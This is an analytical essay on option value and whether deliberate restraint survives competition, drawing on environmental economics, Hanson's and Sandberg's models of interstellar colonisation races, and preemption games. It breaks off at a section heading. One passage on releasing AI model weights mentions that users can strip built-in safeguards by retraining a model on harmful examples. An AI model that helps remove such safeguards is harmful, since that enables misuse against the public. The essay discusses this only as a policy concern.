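# Whether deliberate preservation of options can survive competition and selection

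## What does keeping options open mean, and how could competition undermine it?

Option preservation means deliberately avoiding or delaying steps that would permanently remove choices one may later want. For example, a government might leave a forest standing until biologists have surveyed it, or a company might hold back a product it could never recall. Economists worked out the reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land and roads, and it applies wherever someone can act now or act later with better information. The reasoning assumes that the choice will still be available later. Competition puts that assumption in doubt, because another actor may move first or grow faster in the meantime.

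An irreversible step is an action that no one can undo at an acceptable cost. The definition needs the condition about cost because any loss is irreversible in some sense, since time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010). Irreversibility also comes in degrees. People who clear an old forest can sometimes grow a new one that looks much the same but has a different ecology, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Whether the new forest makes up for the old one depends on what a person valued in the old one, so actors with different values may disagree about which steps are irreversible.

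### What waiting is worth

Two 1974 papers founded the subject. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can, in important cases, lower a project's net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

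Suppose an actor with no rivals can build a project that costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chance. The actor will learn which next period, and a gain then counts for as much as a gain today. Building now yields 110 − 100 = 10 on average, so a simple cost-benefit test would favor building. Waiting yields 30 on average, because the actor builds and gains 60 if the project is worth 160, and otherwise doesn't build and loses nothing. The difference of 20 is the option value, which is the gain from being able to decide after learning more instead of deciding now.

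In symbols, with V for the project's worth and E for an average over the possibilities:

E[max(V − 100, 0)] − max(E[V] − 100, 0) = 30 − 10 = 20

The difference in expected payoff between waiting and deciding now arises entirely because an actor who waits learns V before picking the better course, while an actor who decides now must choose by average payoffs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the 1974 model and proved that waiting's advantage is never negative, since the average of a maximum cannot be less than the maximum of the averages (a case of Jensen's inequality).

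Option value can be zero, though. If the 60 were 110, the actor would build whatever the news, so building now and waiting would both yield 35. Option value is also zero if the actor can recover the full 100 after a bad result, or if the uncertainty is never resolved. The OECD chapter accordingly treats delay as valuable only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present.

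Economists have two measures of option value, which they confused for a while. Fisher argued that the measure in the environmental literature is equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof he later published. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact relation: the environmental measure is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, and the investment measure is the net gain from waiting. When delay doesn't reduce the value of a gain, as in the example, both are 20. If a gain next period counts for only nine-tenths as much as the same gain today, waiting yields 27, the environmental measure is 18 and the investment measure is 17. The investment measure is the one to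 use when deciding whether to wait, because it already includes the loss from delay.

Delay is not good in itself. Waiting is better than deciding to preserve the forest for ever if new information might favour clearing it. Waiting is better than clearing the forest at once only if its expected value is higher, and the farm income lost in the meantime can make immediate clearing the better choice. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

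The size of option value in practice is unclear. The same chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to price the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the answers implied that respondents valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay, on average, for the improvement. These results differ too much to support a general estimate. The size matters a good deal when an actor has rivals. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the cost of delay is below 20, so the risk that a rival might spoil the project in the meantime could make waiting a mistake.

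### Why rivals could want the same delay

Suppose three groups have claims on a wooded valley. One wants timber, another wants wildlife and the third wants a quiet place to pray. None of them yet knows what the forest contains, or what its own members will care about in thirty years. Clearing the valley now would end the other two uses and stop the timber group from finding out whether the trees were worth more standing. Each group may therefore prefer a delay to a gamble on which of them gets to decide today. They can agree to wait without agreeing on how the valley should be used. But each group has to expect that waiting will reveal something worth knowing, and that it will still have a say when that happens. A group that is certain of its aims, or certain that the others will shut it out later, has little reason to wait.

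The release of AI model weights is a current example. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can withhold weights now and publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on openly released models, makes this point and adds that users can get round the built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that one way to do so is to retrain the model on harmful examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a conclusion relevant to rivals, that managing misuse is a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

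Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only the actors who have no other route to a comparable one. Well-funded attackers may steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's outputs or use a competitor's release. In the baseline of his mathematical model, they obtain a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, while defenders with fewer resources need about 1.43 years. He assumed these figures rather than estimating them from real delays, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions. Even so, his argument exposes a weakness in the case for waiting, because a developer can keep its own model private and still fail to preserve the choice of whether the world should have such a model in general circulation.

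### Three ways to lose an option

The spread of farming is a useful case because it took thousands of years and nobody planned it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi outlines what he considers a plausible reading of the evidence. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen to end the foraging life if anyone had been able to choose. He calls this an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition.

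When farmers drove a band of foragers off its hunting grounds, the band lost the option to keep foraging there. Its members may have wanted to go on foraging as much as ever, and may have made no mistake. Losing an option to a rival requires only that someone else can seize, use up or spoil what the option depends on.

Other bands kept their land by ploughing it. In this case the holder gives up the option in order to keep up with competitors, and no one takes anything from it. An AI developer would do the same if it published weights it would rather have held back, because competitors were winning users with theirs. The developer would survive with its aims intact, but it would have made the irreversible choice it meant to postpone.

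The remaining way competition can undermine options is harder to notice, because the people involved need not feel any loss. An option can remain open even though its holder's successors no longer want it. The descendants of foragers who took up farming grew up as farmers, and many presumably had no wish to go back. Assadi argues more generally that competition can change what actors value, so even if someone later stops the competition and chooses deliberately, the competition will already have shaped that choice. His most extreme example, which he admits is speculative, is digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Under uncontrolled competition, they might become steadily more devoted to work and lose whatever does not help them compete, possibly including conscious experience, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

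Protecting against one of these losses may not prevent the others. A wall around the valley keeps rivals out, but the people inside can still gradually stop caring about the trees.

### Incentives and selection

Competition affects restraint through incentives and through selection. Incentives change what an actor does. For example, a developer who sees customers leaving may decide to release early, and a subsidy or a fine may reverse that decision. Selection can make a behaviour common even if no actor changes course, because the actors who already behave that way survive, grow or spread more than others.

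A small difference in growth rates is enough for selection to reduce a group to a tiny minority. In a simple example, a patient group and a hasty group start at equal size. The patient group grows by 2% a generation, and the hasty group, which uses up its resources sooner, grows by 3%. The patient group makes up about 27% of the total after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500, even though nobody has converted or attacked its members and there are more of them than at the start. The example assumes that haste brings faster growth. If patience brought faster growth, selection would favour restraint.

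An actor that no bribe or threat could move is safe from bad incentives, but others can still outgrow it, which is why selection worries people who think about very long futures. In the economist Robin Hanson's 1998 model of space colonisation, as Assadi describes it, agents who want resources for anything besides reproducing may gradually lose out to agents who want them only to reproduce.

Yet many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today. Assadi notes, for example, that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why such cases offer little reassurance. First, people now live far above subsistence, so they can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. They would lose that ability in a Malthusian condition, in which population or copying grows until each member has only enough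 to survive and reproduce. Second, technology now changes so quickly that a practice seldom stays advantageous long enough to displace its competitors. If progress slowed, selection would have time to eliminate the less competitive practices. Neither a Malthusian condition nor slower progress is certain, so the long-run outcome remains open.

### Equilibrium, evolutionary stability and the commons

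Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, so it can be used to analyse whether restraint can last. A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no actor can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Suppose two developers are both withholding their model weights. If neither would gain by releasing while the other waits, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual release may be one too, if withholding alone achieves nothing once the other developer has released. The same situation can therefore have a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the actors can get stuck in the bad one.

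A commons problem is worse because restraint is not an equilibrium. For example, ten boats share a fishery. Catching one extra tonne of fish earns a boat 100 but reduces the value of future catches by 300, a loss shared equally by all ten. The boat bears only 30 of that loss and comes out 70 ahead, while the fleet as a whole loses 200. Each boat has this incentive whatever the others do. If all ten take the extra tonne, each gains 100, loses 300 and ends up 200 worse off than if all had refrained. Options can present the same problem when everyone benefits from keeping them open but whoever closes them keeps the profit.

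Evolutionary stability is the counterpart of Nash equilibrium for populations. A behaviour is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few newcomers who behave differently will do worse and dwindle. E(A, B) denotes how well an actor with behaviour A does when it meets one with behaviour B. Restraint (R) is evolutionarily stable against haste (H) if E(R, R) is greater than E(H, R). It is also stable if those two are equal and E(R, H) is greater than E(H, H), because hasty newcomers then do worse than restrained actors once there are enough of them to meet one another.

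Restraint is a stable equilibrium if no actor gains by abandoning it alone and it returns after small disturbances. Nash equilibrium requires only the first condition. It also measures gains by what the actors want, whereas testing whether restraint survives selection requires measuring them by survival and growth, which can give a different result. If every member of a community dislikes expansion, none of them gains by expanding alone, so restraint is a Nash equilibrium. But if a newcomer likes expansion and multiplies faster as a result, its descendants can take over even though every original member behaves exactly as before.

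## Would the fastest colonists win space, and how much would their race consume?

Haste beats patience in the long run only if it brings faster growth and the competition lasts long enough. Both conditions would seem to hold for space colonisation, because colonists light-years apart could compete for millions of years with nobody able to restrain them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) works out how such colonists would behave. Its mathematics supports, with large qualifications, the claim that the first and fastest colonists win. It does not establish that their race burns up most of what they were racing for, as the title suggests, because that depends on physics that Hanson left open.

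### The rule at the leading edge

Hanson thought astronomers searching for extraterrestrial life relied too much on intuition about what advanced civilisations would want. Some expected selection to favour restraint. He quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that warlike societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so those that lasted long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least inclined to conquer it. Hanson asked instead who would remain at the edge of an expanding wave of colonies after a very long time.

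In Hanson's model, space is mostly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis and then launches "seeds", probes that can found new colonies. An oasis goes to whoever lands there first, because Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony can act independently, that technology has stopped improving, and that nothing travels faster than light. Under these conditions, selection favours faster colonists at the frontier, because slower ones fall behind it.

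The central quantity is generational growth, G, the average number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next destination:

G = R / (C · A)

R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by launch, minus what it used for the launch facility. C is the amount of resources needed for one more seed. A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the trip. Staying longer raises R, flying farther raises A, and building faster or tougher seeds raises C.

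If x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time from one landing to the next, a lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The colonists at the leading edge are those whose strategy maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more, since a lineage with G below 1 dies out. If G is above 1, the lineage has more descendants than it needs to survive, so some of them could give up the surplus and pull ahead by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther. G is therefore exactly 1 at a stable leading edge.

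As an invented example of the rule, suppose each seed uses one unit of resources and flies at half the speed of light, and half of the seeds still working fail in every 10 light-years.

| Years before launch | Seeds the colony can afford | Distance at which one survives | Years from landing to landing | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 50 light-years | 150 | 0.333c |
| 75 | 256 | 80 light-years | 235 | 0.340c |
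| 100 | 512 | 90 light-years | 280 | 0.321c |

The lineage that waits 75 years to launch takes the lead over one that launched 25 years earlier, and loses 255 of its 256 seeds. This illustrates Hanson's first result, that however fast colonies grow, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

He also found that making seeds tougher can help far more than launching more of them. If the risk of failure is the same in every light-year, halving that risk replaces A with its square root, so a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. In the example, a colony whose seeds lost half their number every 20 light-years would need to launch 16 instead of 256, so it could put up to 16 times as many resources into each.

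### Patience at the frontier

The leading-edge rule fits the slogan "first and fastest wins", but other results complicate it. One is that the winners don't leave early, because a group that left during a boom would lose more than its head start was worth. In the table, the colony doubles its resources five times in the first 50 years, three times in the next 25 and only once in the 25 after that, and the best time to launch is when the doubling slows. Hanson proves that this holds at the leading edge when the risk per light-year is constant. It also holds throughout a travelling wave, a pattern of colonisation that keeps its shape as it moves outward. He infers that colonists with the values selection favours would not leave our solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, had begun to slow.

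A stranger result is that colonists in a travelling wave have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, because the value of landing somewhere depends on its distance from the front, not on the date. They would willingly invest in a project that took ten thousand years if it put enough descendants in the same position relative to the front when it finished. They would value a return much less if it arrived behind the front.

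Selection in this model penalises colonies for falling behind, so waiting survives at the frontier only when it helps a colony expand, as when the colony spends the time building better probes. Most option preservation doesn't help in this way. If a colony leaves a star system untouched until it knows what the system is good for, the return on waiting may never let it catch up with the wave, and its lineage drops out of the lead.

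The result might suggest that front-runners would also invest heavily in research, and Hanson notes that it may be relevant to later models of research. But his model assumes fixed technology, so it doesn't cover a race in which some colonists are still making discoveries.

### Behind the frontier

Most of the colonised volume would lie well behind the leading edge, and bad luck would put many lineages there. Each generation of these lineages stays longer at an oasis than the one before. As good oases fill up, seeds try to land at more kinds of places. However, colonists will not tolerate growth below a certain rate, and they will never occupy more than a certain fraction of the oases. If the colonists left behind have kept their ancestors' values, they try to catch up instead of settling down.

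Hanson therefore expected few colonists far behind the frontier and a great deal of unused matter. Enclosing a star to collect its light, or extracting its mass, might take too long to be worthwhile. He ended by comparing the wave of colonization to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He thought such a wave might already have passed our region, which would help explain why nearby stars look undisturbed. A survey of 230 Sun-like stars had found that matter near each star intercepted less than 1% of its light.

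The image of a fire that leaves the trunks standing fits rather badly with the paper's title, since most of the forest remains unburned. But the trunks, meaning the resources left behind, survive because the fastest colonists have no time to use them, not because anyone chose to spare them. Others may want them later. Hanson admits that a slower wave of colonists with different preferences could follow the first and live on what it left. If the second wave moved at less than 79% of the first one's speed, it would cover less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. He calls his neglect of slower waves perhaps the paper's most serious omission. Patient colonists might have their best prospects in such a wave, although the resources that are quickest to use would already be gone.

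Less than three months later, in *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) instead expected colonists to use nearly all the matter and energy they could economically reach. He allowed that a group might leave some places fallow as nature preserves, for the information they would generate. But he found it much harder to imagine most places being preserved, because extra information would be worth less and less, groups that used more of their resources would have an advantage, and keeping poachers out of so much space would take a lot of resources. The two papers differ on how much would go unused, but neither describes a group gaining ground in the race by setting resources aside for later.

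### Coordination, borders and colonists who stay

The 1998 model assumes that colonies act independently. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about life a million years from now, Hanson instead imagined a strong central government that kept all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years, with each colonist working to prevent deviations among neighbours and descendants. If colonists with that personality wanted slow colonisation, it would be slow.

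The government would have to establish its control in time. In Hanson's account, the crucial era begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away. Once growth and innovation slow, forces sent later no longer have this advantage. The farther they fall behind a fast frontier, the less they can threaten or reward anyone on it. Once enough colonists, with enough variety among them, have got far enough away, the government could no longer contain competition.

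In the 1998 model, colonists with the selected values wait to leave until growth slows, and that slowdown also weakens the centre's ability to punish them. Rules for the frontier would therefore need to be in force before the most competitive colonists had any reason to go.

Coordination might also be partial, with large regions that keep internal peace while competing with one another. Hanson had written that such regions should still fear falling too far behind their neighbours. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders, so that the interiors might stay relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an email to a discussion list, Hanson (1998) doubted that they would stay so for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. The 2008 chapter partly answers the question. An intense race might select for "threads",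 groups of colonists who cooperate along a shared path through space, exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Such a thread suffers from congestion only at its surface, as Dai had supposed. The threads that perform better still take over more of the frontier, so cooperation inside a thread would not by itself slow the race.

The chapter also suggests that space behind the wave might not stay empty. A lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay where they are. A few of them at scattered oases would be enough to repopulate the area. They would be hard to dislodge, because Hanson assumes that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort, but the attacker would not gain its resources.

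Who ends up with most of space then depends on which lineages passed through each region at the front and which of those left people behind. Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so Hanson thinks the habits of those who stay could be somewhat arbitrary. They might build monuments or keep the remaining resources intact while they decide how to use them. Speed therefore determines who gets the chance to settle a region, but not what they do afterwards.

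Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He thought the evolutionary approach was reasonable only if there were "enough" generations of colonisation, variety among colonists and stability in their personalities across generations.

### Does the first to leave arrive first?

In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, studied two groups from the same civilisation that start from the same place and try to claim as much of the universe as possible. He assumed that both have mature technology, convert matter into energy perfectly and keep whatever they claim. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins outright by sending probes of the same mass to the same places and using its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on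 a few targets and send faster probes there, but the richer group could then do the same. The poorer group therefore has to rely on secrecy, surprise or luck.

Leaving first can be a mistake, because a faster probe launched later may arrive sooner. If one probe leaves at speed v₁ and another follows after a delay d at speed v₂, the second reaches a distance L first when d + L/v₂ is less than L/v₁. Over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of one billionth of the speed of light justifies waiting a year. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology is mature. The richer group would then win, so the poorer one has a motive to launch early and in secret.

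Stopping nearby to gather fuel can also beat heading straight for the target. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes at 0.83c and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If the rival first harvests nearby systems, it can arrive in 214 years, including the time spent harvesting. To win, it must harvest for at least 7 years to gather enough fuel, but no more than 40, or the leader gets too far ahead. Sandberg considers this a blunder by the first group, which could have harvested the same systems itself.

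The first mover's advantage is more secure when the rivals start far apart. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) considers a civilisation that begins to expand only after it has seen another one expanding. As the feasible travel speed rises for both, the latecomer benefits up to a point and then loses ground. If the other civilisation started 100 million light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light, its frontier is still 50 million light-years off when the first sign of it arrives, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 0.99c, the frontier is only 1 million light-years off. Two such neighbours on opposite sides of the sky could enclose a civilisation in every direction.

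### How much would the race burn?

Neither of Hanson's works on the frontier estimates what fraction of all resources the race would destroy. The 2008 chapter assumes that colonists cannot quickly reuse the resources they use to launch seeds, but this assumption doesn't determine how much they would consume. Colonies that obey the leading-edge rule could consume very different amounts. A colony might collect all the light of a star like the Sun for a thousand years, use it all for launches and then leave, having consumed about one ten-millionth of the light that the star emits over a life of ten billion years. If it could instead convert the star's whole mass into energy within a few decades, it might leave almost nothing.

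The speed of light limits how quickly colonists could consume the resources of space. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) points out that they cannot use up a galaxy 100,000 light-years across in less than 100,000 years, or the Virgo cluster, some 60 million light-years away, in less than 60 million. The same limit would prevent a galactic government from stopping them. However, a minimum time does not limit the total consumed, and the paper expects life eventually to consume everything within reach.

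A better reason to expect modest losses is that going slightly faster takes much more energy near the speed of light. Accelerating a probe of mass m takes kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Going from 0.99c to 0.999c multiplies that energy by about 3.5 but shortens a trip of about 1,010 years, to a star 1,000 light-years away, by only nine years. Sandberg makes the same point in terms of mass. If a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them, their speed is c√(1 − f²). Burning half the mass gives 0.87c, and burning 90% gives 0.995c.

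Other obstacles increase the resources needed. A probe has to slow down when it arrives, so even with an ideal rocket its launch mass must be 3.7 times its payload at 0.87c and 19.9 times at 0.995c. Dust grains strike with enough energy to destroy a light probe, and interstellar gas acts on it like a beam of radiation. Heavier shielding helps, and a civilisation could in principle keep adding more for a long time, but Sandberg thinks other problems eventually cap the speed. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) also argues that any ambitious civilisation would probably face much the same practical speed limit. It adds that flights between galaxies take so much longer than building new ships that the frontier moves almost as fast as the ships.

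Sandberg concludes that fuelling for speed would use up very little of the space that colonists could reach. A single solar system can supply enough fuel for probes with γ = 2. For γ = 100,000,000, far beyond anything he thinks likely to be practical, colonists would have to harvest a region with only 464 times the radius.

### How many hops?

The other physical objection is that selection may have too few generations to have much effect. In Hanson's model, seeds fail more often the farther they fly, so the quickest way to cover a great distance is to stop frequently and build colonies. With hops of 80 light-years, as in the example above, crossing the galaxy takes about 1,250 generations. If a patient lineage and a hasty one start out equal and the patient one produces 1% fewer colonies each generation, it ends up with about 3.5 of every million colonies. If crossing the galaxy takes only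 two hops, it ends up with 49.5% of them.

Colonists may well need only a few hops. Sandberg describes his earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, then repeats the process to reach the stars inside each one. Some stops would be worthwhile on longer journeys, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to its surroundings. Armstrong calculates that a probe travelling at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to speed up again, which still allows very few generations.

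If there were only a few generations of colonists, selection on values would be weaker, but the incentives would be the same. Hanson notes that some colonists might set out already determined to win no matter what. Perhaps some of them would have locust values, a hypothetical preference for expanding and consuming as fast as possible without wanting the resources for anything else. If enough of the first colonists were like that, the frontier could look much as he describes without a long period of selection.

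*Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay, argues for the opposite view on physical grounds. It objects that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes waste most of the journey by doing nothing until they arrive. A probe that gathered matter and copied itself on the way could spread out and reach a whole galaxy at once, so it might take most of that galaxy from an inert probe launched thousands of years earlier. It could also carry a society that improved its engines in flight. But the matter it collected would be nearly stationary, so the probe would have to accelerate part of it by throwing the rest backwards. The essay concludes that a large proportion of the reachable resources, perhaps most, would be used as rocket fuel.

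A commenter replied that picking up matter at such speeds would slow the probe down, and that going from 0.99c to 0.999c gains so little that flying straight would matter more than flying faster. The essay's author answered that a probe could stop rarely and still average more than 0.9c, but conceded that rivals would then compete mainly to make fewer stops. This weakens the case for enormous waste, since a probe that rarely stops has few chances to consume anything. The author also assumed that anything physically possible would become feasible with enough research, and described the engineering limits as work still to be done.

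### A contest for the next galaxy

A simple model helps to show why people can accept the same physics and still disagree about the waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy, and both want a second galaxy of equal worth. Each burns some of its own half to compete, and wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of everything burned. If player A burns a and player B burns b, A ends up with

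(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

When both are burning the same amount a, burning a little more gains A 1/(4a) for every extra unit burned. Both therefore stop at a = 0.25. Together they have burned half of the first galaxy, and they split the second evenly, as they could have done without burning anything. Each ends up with 0.75 instead of 1.

A race with more players consumes more. If n players each begin with 1/n of the first galaxy, each burns (n − 1)/n² of the galaxy, and together they burn (n − 1)/n. Ten players burn 90% of it, and a hundred burn 99%.

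These figures assume that a player who burns twice as much as a rival wins twice as large a share. A more general model raises the amount each player burns to a power r, so that A's share becomes aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ). Economists call this a Tullock contest and use it to study lobbying, among other things. When two players burn the same amount a, the gain from burning a little more is r/(4a), so each burns r/4 and together they burn r/2. If r is 0.1, burning twice as much as a rival wins a share only 7% larger, and the players burn just 5% of the first galaxy. If r is 2, they burn all of it. With n players the total is r(n − 1)/n, as long as they have that much to burn. Adding players can therefore at most double the two-player loss, while changing r can take it from almost nothing to the whole galaxy.

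So the dispute is largely about r, which depends on what the colonists are competing over. Suppose they start far apart and expand towards each other along a line, so that each gets a stretch proportional to its speed. If all their effort goes into kinetic energy, r is 1/(γ(γ + 1)).

| Speed both players reach | Energy per probe, in units of mc² | r | First galaxy burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.005 | 0.50 | 25% |
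| 0.5c | 0.15 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 0.017 | 0.9% |
| 0.999c | 21 | 0.0019 | 0.1% |

If probes can approach the speed of light, Sandberg's argument suggests that diminishing returns would keep the waste small. If practical speeds are much lower, a race between distant rivals could be more wasteful. However, the rivals would also have more time to exchange messages, which *Relativistic Colonization* suggests would make coordination substantially easier.

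The result is very different when both players leave from the same place for the same star. A tiny difference in speed then decides who gets it, so r is in effect enormous until both reach the practical speed limit. After that, a player can still improve its chances by sending more probes. If arrival times vary at random and the first to land keeps the star, each player's chance of winning equals its share of the probes, so r equals 1. If each probe then needed only a thousandth of the resources, each player would send a thousand times as many and consume the same total. Sandberg recognises this possibility and compares the extra probes to lottery tickets, but treats it as an exception. It is a natural outcome when neighbours race for the same targets without agreeing who gets which.

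Fighting could increase the amount the race consumes. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that civilisations in an arms race divert resources from their real goals, and that expansionist ones would leave a largely exhausted volume of space behind an industrial front. If larger fleets win more battles for newly settled stars, extra spending again brings a larger share, and r rises.

The amount burned also depends on the size of the prize. If the second galaxy were worth 20 times as much as the first, the two players would burn all of the first even with r at 0.1, but that would still be less than 5% of the two galaxies' combined value. The model covers only a single step. If the winners then used the second galaxy as fuel in a race for a third, the losses could accumulate, which is another reason the number of hops matters.

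Two players who agreed in advance to divide the second galaxy equally would each gain a quarter of a galaxy compared with the original contest. But the agreement would have to hold even though either player could launch in secret and the other might not find out for thousands of years. Sandberg rejects the view that large-scale settlement would inevitably waste significant resources, but he warns against letting it happen in just any way. If groups lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules, he expects there could be major waste, because nobody could enforce rules afterwards. He also thinks resources may be worth most in the very distant future, in which case using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

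## When does a rival make waiting irrational?

In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 160 or 60. An actor with no rivals gains 10 on average by building now and 30 by waiting to learn its value. Now suppose that n actors want the project and only one can have it. If several try to build at the earliest moment, one wins at random. Only the winner pays the 100, and the losers get nothing.

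If all n actors wait, each has a one-in-n chance of getting the project next period, so each expects 30/n. An actor who builds while the others wait expects 10. Mutual waiting is therefore a Nash equilibrium only if 30/n is at least 10, which requires three or fewer actors. Everyone building at once is an equilibrium for any group of two or more, because an actor who waited while the others built would get nothing.

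| Number of actors | Each expects if all wait | Payoff from building alone | Each expects if all build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The total gain from waiting to learn more is the same however many actors wait, and they have to split it. An actor who builds first, alone, keeps the whole gain from building now. The number of actors who can rationally wait together is therefore limited to the gain from waiting divided by the gain from building now, and greater uncertainty raises that limit. If the project were worth 210 or 10, building now would still yield 10 on average but waiting would yield 55, so up to five actors could wait together.

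Mutual waiting is more fragile than it appears from the table. In this example, it is a stable equilibrium with two actors, but waiting is the better choice only for an actor who is more than 50% sure that the other will wait too. With three actors it is not stable, because waiting is never better than building and is worse if anyone else builds, so even the slightest doubt about the others is enough reason to build.

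The example favors rushing because losers pay nothing. If every builder had to pay 100, two that built at the same time would each lose 45 on average. An actor who saw a rival building would then prefer to stay out or follow later. The remaining question is who would build first, and how early.

### How preemption brings the date forward

Preemption means acting early to stop a rival from acting first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed it for two firms in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In an invented example, two firms can launch similar products. The first to launch, in year t, earns 10t − 20, up to a maximum of 60 in year 8. The other earns 10 regardless of when the first launches.

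If one firm planned to launch in year 8, its rival could launch in year 7 and earn 50 instead of the 10 it would earn by following. The first firm would then prefer to launch in year 6, and so on back to year 3, when leading earns no more than following. Each firm ends up earning 10. They would have earned 70 between them if the first launch had come in year 8, but each had an incentive to launch before the other.

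The leader's launch date depends on what the follower earns. If the follower earned 40, the leader would launch in year 6. If the follower earned nothing, the leader would launch in year 2, when it would only break even. In both cases the two firms earn the same, which economists call rent equalisation. This holds only for two firms. With three or more, behaviour is more complicated and some firms may do better than others.

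Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) modeled several firms adding capacity while demand fluctuated. He found that competition eroded the value of waiting so much that firms invested almost as soon as they could break even.

Waiting can survive even if the winner takes everything. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research toward the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates, which gives both firms a reason to wait. Once a firm has started, it has a constant chance of success per year, so the firm that starts first can still lose.

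A higher chance of success makes it worse to be second, but it also makes the second firm react sooner, because its own opportunity may disappear at any time. A firm considering an early start has to account for the race it would set off. If starting early is never worth more than waiting together until the date that is best for both firms jointly, it is an equilibrium for both to wait. Weeds compares the firms to runners in a long-distance race, who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

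An early race is still an equilibrium in that case, although both firms would do worse. Fudenberg and Tirole argued that when one equilibrium is better for everyone, it is the most reasonable one to expect. That seems optimistic if neither firm can be sure the other will wait, as the example with two builders shows.

In Weeds's numerical results, mutual waiting became more likely when the patent's value was more volatile and when research was less likely to succeed in any given year. With an interest rate of 5% and a patent value that has no upward trend and a volatility of 40% a year, her equations make mutual waiting an equilibrium, though only narrowly, if each project has about a 1% chance of success per year. If that chance is 10%, mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium, because the first to start gains too large an advantage.

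Rivals who do wait may wait too long. Two cooperating firms would start one project first and add the second later. In the waiting equilibrium, each firm delays past the date when cooperating firms would have started the first project, because it fears setting off a race.

### Condominiums in Vancouver

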